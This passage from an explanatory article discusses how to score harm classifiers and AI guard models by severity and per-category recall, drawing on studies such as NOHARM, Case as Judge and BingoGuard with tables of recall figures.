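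Testers can reduce this uncertainty by collecting extra severe cases, measuring recall on them, and multiplying that recall by the number of severe cases in real traffic. With 300 threats instead of 10, the standard deviation falls from 155 points to about 28, but the extra threats have to resemble real ones.

Wrong severity labels also distort a score more when it gives them a large weight. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested medical advice from AI. Three physicians rated the harm of each possible error, and an error counted as severe only if all three agreed. Otherwise it dropped one level. This rule keeps doubtful cases from dominating the score, but it can also hide severe harm. If each physician independently recognised 80% of severe errors, all three would recognise only 51%.

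Wu and colleagues also report the share of cases with a potentially severe error, a measure that needs no weights. It ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across the AI systems. A program that recommended nothing would have reached 37%, because omitting a necessary test or treatment can also cause severe harm. If the score had ignored omissions, that program would have looked safe, just as Nemotron looked safe because clarifying questions were lightly penalized.

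### Recall for the worst category

A single total can still hide failures in one category. A missed-harm total of 250 could come from 250 missed insults, or from 50 missed insults and two missed threats. Reporting the components separately avoids this. *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* gives a weighted score, an unweighted score and scores for each scenario. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) grades unsafe replies from OpenAI's models as negligible, low, moderate or high in harm and shows how many fall into each group.

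Anyone who still wants one number can use the lowest recall of any category, which needs no severity weights. In the worked example, it is 40% for A and 85% for B. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this measure for a moderation system at Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social network also known as RedNote. The system labels posts about hostility between men and women as safe, low risk, medium risk or high risk. For each new post, it finds up to 16 similar earlier posts that people have labelled, and those that are similar enough vote on the new post's label.

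Lu and colleagues tested what happens when the collection of earlier posts contains many more examples of some labels than others, while keeping its total size the same.

| Largest label compared with smallest | Macro F1 | Lowest recall of any label |
|---|---:|---:|
| Equal | 83.8% | 76.6% |
| 2 times | 81.8% | 71.9% |
| 4 times | 76.5% | 63.7% |
| 8 times | 69.3% | 51.4% |

Macro F1 fell by 14.5 percentage points, and the lowest recall of any label fell by 25.2. Even a macro average therefore understated how much the imbalance hurt the weakest label. The test also supports the idea that having too few examples lowers recall, though Lu and colleagues don't say which label did worst in each row.

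The category with the lowest recall may be a mild one. In the main test, the system caught 90% of high-risk posts, 81% of medium-risk posts and 76% of low-risk posts, so improving the lowest recall would have meant working on the mildest violations. But scoring a system by its lowest recall also penalises excessive caution, because "safe" is one of the labels and a system that called every post high risk would have zero recall on safe posts.

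Categories with few test examples make the lowest recall look worse than it is. Suppose a classifier has a true recall of 90% in each of ten categories, with 20 test examples per category. The lowest measured recall will be about 79% on average, just by chance. Adding more small categories lowers it further, so testers can't fairly compare the lowest recall between benchmarks with different taxonomies.

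An operator can avoid some of these problems by setting a minimum recall for each grave category at a fixed false positive rate. A minimum of 80% on threats would rule out A. B's measured recall of 90% meets that minimum, but catching nine threats out of ten shows with 95% confidence only that its true recall is above about 61%. To show that its true recall is above 80%, B would have to catch at least 14 threats in a row. Choosing the minimum is still a value judgement, but it is easier to discuss than how many insults equal a threat.

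Regulators and standards bodies don't appear to require severity-weighted scores or minimum recall for harm classifiers. The closest official example is a patient-safety measure from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which weights events by their number and their harm. Wu and colleagues compare their score to this measure. A platform would have less evidence for its weights than a hospital, because it rarely learns what a missed threat led to, while hospitals can often follow what happens to a patient after an error.

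### Severity within a category

Both the weighted total and the minimum recall usually treat everything in a category as equally severe. *BingoGuard* instead grades AI replies within each of 11 topics, such as weapons, self-harm and profanity. Level 0 is safe, and levels 1 to 4 are increasingly harmful. The grade depends on seven aspects of the reply, including whether it discusses something or gives instructions for it, whether it affects one person or a group, and whether it warns against the harm or encourages it.

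Ordinary datasets contain few replies with known severity, so the BingoGuard team generated them. Language models rewrote harmful replies at each of the four severity levels, and people kept 273 to 502 good ones per level. The team then fine-tuned a separate model to write replies at each level and used the output to train a guard model with 8 billion parameters. People checked the severity labels of all 988 replies in the test set.

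The table shows the share of harmful replies that five models caught.

| Severity | BingoGuard | GPT-4o | ShieldGemma | WildGuard | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Level 1 | 19% | 21% | 15% | 7% | 10% |
| Level 2 | 75% | 69% | 70% | 50% | 46% |
| Level 3 | 95% | 93% | 94% | 86% | 77% |
| Level 4 | 97% | 93% | 94% | 83% | 75% |
| All levels | 79% | 77% | 76% | 65% | 59% |

All five models caught far more of the severe replies than of the mild ones, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Detailed instructions probably contain clearer signs of harm than a general discussion. But part of the difference is deliberate, because many policies treat level 1 as safe. The team left level 1 out of the training data for detecting harm after finding that including it made the model worse on other benchmarks. The test is also weak evidence about rarity, since the team chose how many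 replies to include at each level.

WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 caught slightly fewer replies at level 4 than at level 3. The BingoGuard team suspects that WildGuard's training data consisted mostly of severe replies. That could explain its poor recall on levels 1 and 2, but not the small drop at level 4.

Severity weights can change the ranking here too. GPT-4o caught more replies overall than ShieldGemma, mainly because it caught more at level 1. If each level had the same number of replies and the levels were weighted 1, 3, 9 and 27, ShieldGemma would miss about 6% less weighted harm than GPT-4o. But the two models differ by at most 1.4 percentage points at each of the top three levels, so chance could easily explain this reversal.

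A guard model's ordinary score isn't a good measure of severity. At every severity level, Llama Guard 3 rated harmful replies more than 90% likely to be unsafe on average. The test has 279 requests with several replies of different severity. Llama Guard 3's scores ranked the replies in the wrong order for 56 of these requests, and BingoGuard's probabilities did so for 80. An operator who raises the threshold to review only the most severe cases may therefore miss some of them and keep milder ones.

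Asking the model for a severity level works better. BingoGuard's macro F1 for severity was 78.4%, compared with 54.3% for GPT-4o with five examples in its instructions. *FlexGuard* (2026) trains a guard model to give a severity score from 0 to 100, so each operator can choose a threshold that suits its policy.

Learning to grade severity doesn't seem to help a model find more harm. *BingoGuard* reports in its abstract that severity training significantly improved detection, but the paper's comparison doesn't support this. The 8-billion-parameter model caught 79.2% of harmful replies with severity training and 78.9% without it, and its average F1 on three public benchmarks was slightly lower with it (84.1% against 84.5%). Replacing easy training examples with ones that an earlier version of the model had missed raised detection by 3.3 percentage points.

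People also disagree about which severity level a reply belongs to. When at least three people graded each of 200 replies, their agreement was 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. With weights of 1, 3, 9 and 27, moving a reply by one level triples its weight or cuts it to a third. Anyone who uses such weights in a test should therefore report how often the ranking changes, both when different people assign the levels and when the weights change.
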